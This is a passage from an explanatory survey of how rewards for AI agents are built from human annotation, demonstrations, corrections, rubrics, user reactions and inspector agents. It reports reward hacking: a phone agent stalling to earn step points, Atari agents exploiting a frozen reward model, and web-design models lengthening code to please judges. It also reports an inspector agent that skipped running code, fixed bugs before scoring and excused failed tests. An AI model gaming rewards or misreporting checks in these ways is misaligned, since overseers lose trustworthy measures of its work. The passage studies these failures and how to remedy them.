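Marks on single moments can teach an agent to avoid necessary detours. Suppose the table-clearing robot has put a cup in the middle of the tray, and the plates will fit only if it takes the cup out. Annotators may mark removing the cup as a step backwards. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent trained on such marks may hesitate to take a step that people have often marked as a mistake, even if it is the only way to reach the goal.

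Later marks could make up for this, since the agent also gains reward when the plates go in. But people have to mark that later progress, and discounting shrinks the reward for it. If the agent loses 1 point for taking out the cup and gains 2 points for the plates 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces those 2 points to about 0.73. The agent then does better by leaving the cup where it is.

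An annotator who judged by regret, as Knox and colleagues describe, would count taking the cup out as good because it is the first step in the best way to finish. But the annotator would have to realise that the plates won't fit. Abramson and colleagues suggest judging longer stretches of behaviour instead, but this gives the agent fewer rewards to learn from.

### What happens when annotators disagree

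Agreement between annotators ranges from nearly perfect to poor, depending on the question. They may also be unsure of their own judgement. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters were highly confident in only 47% of their ratings of how natural the patient-care robot's behaviour looked.

Most reward models simply pool everyone's answers. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers clip A to clip B, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the model predicts A with probability $q$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two clips' total rewards is then

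$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When annotators split evenly between two clips, the difference is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The difference is 0.41 if 60% prefer clip A and 2.2 if 90% do.

The difference therefore depends on how many people prefer A, not on how much they care. Suppose six of ten annotators slightly prefer a robot that clears the table quickly, while the other four strongly object because it chips the plates. The quick clip still gets the higher reward. If these are its only two options, an agent that maximises this reward will always work quickly, not just 60% of the time.

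Random mistakes are less harmful. If everyone prefers A to B but 10% of answers are wrong, the difference between their learned rewards falls from a very large number to 2.2, but A still gets the higher reward. With only a few labels per clip, such mistakes can make the reward model unstable, so Xue and colleagues restricted its predictions. With simulated annotators who were wrong up to 20% of the time, a much stronger restriction than usual worked best.

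Errors that annotators share don't average out. The short-sighted annotators in Xue and colleagues' study all gave too much weight to the end of a clip, so adding more of them wouldn't correct the bias. Tiredness could cause random errors, such as pressing the wrong key, or shared ones. If tired annotators all stop checking the details, the reward model learns to ignore details.

### Which failures more labels would cure

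If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three annotators is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. But if the camera angle makes a robot hand appear to hold an object, all five will probably be fooled. What helps depends on where the error comes from:

| Failure | Would more labels of the same kind help? | What else would help |
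|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Yes | Several annotators per clip |
| Reward model imitates people poorly | Yes, up to a point | Stopping training earlier |
| Labels are out of date | Only if they cover recent behaviour | Labelling throughout training |
| The clip hides what matters | No | Other camera angles, measurements, full logs |
| Wrong work looks convincing | No | More time, better ways to check |
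| Annotators judge only the next step | No | Longer clips, more knowledge of the task |
| Annotators want different things | No, they only measure the split better | A decision about whose standard applies |

Even where more labels would help, it matters which attempts people label. About 83% of the drawer robot's initial failures didn't involve opening the wrong drawer. If people labelled its attempts at random, most of the failures they marked would be ones that Robometer already scored correctly.

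## How are annotation and written rewards combined?

Annotation and written rewards have different weaknesses, so developers often use one to make up for the other. Most commonly, they train an agent on demonstrations and then let it practise with a written reward. People can also judge the reward function itself, or supply criteria for a language model to apply.

### Demonstrations first, then practice

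An agent that never succeeds can't learn from a pass-or-fail reward, so developers often train it to clone demonstrations first. Even a mediocre cloned policy helps. The untrained table-clearing robot had a 10% chance of placing each of the six items, so it cleared the table once in a million attempts. If cloning raises that chance to 70%, the robot clears the table in 12% of attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from the reward.

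Practice in turn covers situations that the recordings leave out. Wei and colleagues give the example of a web agent that logs out of an account and then has to edit the user's profile. If the agent was trained on data from an earlier version of itself that never logged out, it has had no chance to learn to log back in.

The first published version of the Go program AlphaGo also started from human demonstrations. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to tasks without a written reward. Its agents cloned an expert's play on nine Atari games and then practised with a reward model trained on human comparisons of clips. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires a lot of exploration, agents without demonstrations made no progress however many comparisons they got. Clips of aimless play are much alike, so the agent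 learns little from comparisons of them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining demonstrations with comparisons also beat cloning alone on every game except *Private Eye*.

Most of the comparisons came from a simulated teacher. Demonstrations didn't always help, and they made the agent worse on *Enduro* because the expert played that game fairly badly. They also didn't prevent reward hacking. When the researchers froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit the model in three games, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. Persistent hacking didn't occur when people or the simulated teacher kept labelling during training.

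### A phone agent that learned to stall

Practice also requires a way to recognise success. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reliable success signal is rarely available for ordinary desktop software. In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues at Apple used LLM judges instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate recordings of people doing phone tasks, then practised on up to 512 virtual iPhones at once. One judge compared the screenshots before and after each step, and another decided whether the agent had completed the task.

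The researchers wrote the points themselves. A step that makes progress earns 1 point, and completing the task earns 2. Running out of steps costs 0.75, and falsely claiming success costs 1. The success rates were:

| Training | UINavBench (iPhone) | AndroidWorld | iOSWorld (invented iPhone apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 16.7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Then practice, judged at the end | 21.6% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
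| Then practice, judged at every step | 32.4% | 32.8% | 2.3% |

AndroidWorld is the most convincing of these tests because the agent had practised only on iPhones and because code checks the outcome, so an agent can't score well just by producing output that a language model rates highly. On iOSWorld, the score fell from 4.5% to 2.3%, a difference of three tasks, and the agent sometimes searched the App Store for apps that exist only in the benchmark.

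In an earlier run, the agent had learned to drag out its attempts to collect more points for individual steps. Suppose a task takes 8 steps and the limit is 30. Finishing promptly earns 8 + 2 = 10 points, while taking 30 steps that all look useful earns 30 − 0.75 = 29.25. Duan and colleagues solved this by halving the value of step points with each step into the future, while leaving the final reward undiscounted. Counted from the first step, the step points then total at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so finishing is worth about 4 points and stalling about 1.25.

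### Corrections during practice

Physical robots can't practise on hundreds of copies of the same kitchen, so people often step in when an attempt goes wrong. The written reward can stay simple. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives the robot 10 points for success and subtracts 0.05 for each step without success. Succeeding at step 50 earns a total of 7.55 points and succeeding at step 100 earns 5.05, so the reward favours working quickly.

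In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a mobile robot learned from a success-or-failure reward and human takeovers. People controlled 15% to 20% of the steps early in training and 0% to 3% near the end. The corrections trained the robot's value function and weren't copied directly by the policy, so an operator's clumsy movements do less harm. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer interventions than an earlier method and an 8.6% improvement in average success on five robot-arm tasks, such as folding a towel.

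Corrections let the robot reach a rare success sooner, but somebody still has to watch it, and not all corrections are good. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to steer. Too many corrections can also distort the training data. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), a method that drew half its data from interventions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three tasks because it concentrated too much on the situations in which people took over.

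### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, but a robot may apply it in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Ratner and colleagues later used the same assumption to merge rewards written for separate environments.

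Suppose the reward for an attempt is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights the designer really wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment in which the designer tested the reward. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

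Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in $\tilde M$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the prior probability of those weights. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. It is hard to calculate, so one approximation treats the written reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

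In the main example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer tests it on a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for a dirt square and −0.2 for a grass square. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. No behaviour on the test map touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in $\tilde Z$. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and a large penalty is as likely as before.

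Suppose two routes to the target both cross four dirt squares. One also crosses two squares of lava and the other two squares of grass. Their totals depend on the true weight of lava:

| True weight of lava | Route over lava | Route over grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| −1 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

If the code gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that takes the code literally crosses the lava. So does a robot that averages over the three possibilities, since the average is also 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot pick the route with the best worst case, which goes over grass. In their simulations, the robot also avoided lava when it had only raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

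The method protects against situations the designer didn't foresee, but it makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. It also assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tested it. The CoastRunners score failed in the game it was written for, so this method would treat the boat's circling as what the designer wanted. No participants wrote rewards for the experiments, which used weights that were random or chosen by the researchers.

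A robot can also ask for help when it is unsure. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), software searches for environments in which the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster. The designer still has to recognise the problem and know how to fix it.

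### Checking reward code against human preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, check a reward before any agent trains on it. A person ranks some attempts, the code computes a return for each, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

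$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

For example, suppose a car earns 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked, but a person would probably rank it lower. A completed trip, staying parked, a crash and this policy form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With a crash penalty above 90 points, it would be 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all attempts start from the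 same situations, so designers can still use it to speed up learning.

In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the game Hungry Thirsty. Seeing the coefficient raised their rate of picking a reward that trained a good agent by 41%. Participants reported much less mental effort with the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it.

Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. For Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preferences and the return of each clip under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient:

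| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents that landed on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings is barely statistically significant, and with five or six people per group, its size is very uncertain. The coefficient didn't reduce tuning much.

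The researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a loss for training a reward model directly. This loss has an upper limit, which limits the effect of a wrong answer on training. If the model's returns for two clips differ by 20 and the person mistakenly picks the clip with the lower return, the usual cross-entropy loss is 20, but the new loss is at most 2. The new loss matched or beat cross-entropy on three simulated tasks.

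Human preferences can also guide a language model that writes reward code. In REvolve, people compare the trained policies, and the method keeps the reward functions used to train the preferred ones. REvolve is the strongest published method overall in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but the paper groups it with methods that use benchmark scores, so its lead isn't evidence that human preferences help.

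These methods give the designer readable code and reveal some errors early. But a reward can match every human judgement and still fail on behaviour that nobody compared.

### Checklists applied by a language model

Some qualities are easy to describe but hard to test with code, such as whether a web page is well laid out. A rubric lists such criteria in plain language, and an LLM judge checks the page against each one. If a page meets 20 of 26 criteria, its reward might be 0.77.

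The Qwen Team tried this in *The Verification Horizon* on 671 web-design tasks, with about 26 criteria per task. More than a third of the criteria concerned function, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout and similar qualities. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. In head-to-head comparisons, though, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Training depends on judgements of individual pages, so the agreement on rankings overstates how useful the judges are for training.

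The judges also received only the code and screenshots. During reinforcement learning, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The Qwen Team therefore built a judge that uses the page. A model plans a list of clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and the judge scores the recording and the code against the criteria. Training on this judge's scores gave better results without making the code longer.

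In another test, the model produced four versions of each page and trained on those the interactive judge selected. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The test didn't compare this with training on unselected pages, so it isn't clear how much the judge contributed.

Rubrics can reward work that no test could assess, and anyone can read the criteria. They still leave out qualities that people notice but struggle to describe, such as how smooth an animation feels.

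### Users' reactions as training data

People who use an agent for their own work often judge it without being asked to annotate anything. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 recordings of the company's senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative and had to quote the words that justified the label. A reply such as "no, revert it" counts against the preceding work. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since people tend to move on when something works.

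Training then treats each stretch of the assistant's work according to the user's reaction. The score of a stretch $S$ is

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the piece of text $y_t$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is its probability before this training. The score is positive if training has made the stretch more likely. The method raises the scores of stretches that users liked and lowers the scores of those they rejected, compared with a running average. It copies the neutral ones as in ordinary cloning.

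The comparison model copied all the recordings without using the labels:

| Benchmark | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aone-bench (internal) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.4% |

The 13.3-point gain on Aone-bench was the largest on any of the five benchmarks the team used. Aone-bench is private, and the team reports the best checkpoint of each method, so the smaller gains on public benchmarks are probably a better guide to what others could expect. Simply leaving out the rejected work lowered the average score on three SWE-bench variants from 41.8% to 37.2%, because even rejected work contains a lot of useful code.

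This method needs neither paid annotators nor tests, and covers whatever people ask for. But users can only object to mistakes they notice, so a bug that surfaces a month later may be labelled neutral. The labelling model may also misclassify a reply.

### An agent that inspects the finished work

When an agent writes a whole program from a description, people would need hundreds of tests to check it. The Qwen Team gave the checking to another agent, which turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives the program an overall score.

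Early versions of the inspector sometimes read the code without running it, repaired bugs before scoring the program, or excused failed tests. The team rewrote the instructions several times and measured how often the inspector picked the best of up to four programs, as judged by the tests people had written for the original projects. The rate rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added even more detailed rules.

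The team then used the inspector to choose training examples for a smaller model, keeping programs that scored at least 8. The model scored 11.4 before training. The results after training were:

| Training data | Examples | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selected by the inspector | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| Everything, without the inspector | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's programs, and the inspector added another 1.9 points. That gain may be partly chance, since the score of the model trained on all the examples fell by 2.0 points between two checkpoints before recovering. Using all the examples worked better than selecting half of them, although it took more training. Inspection is therefore most useful when examples or computing power are limited. It can assess programs that have no tests, but a flaw that the inspector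 doesn't test for still ends up in the training data.
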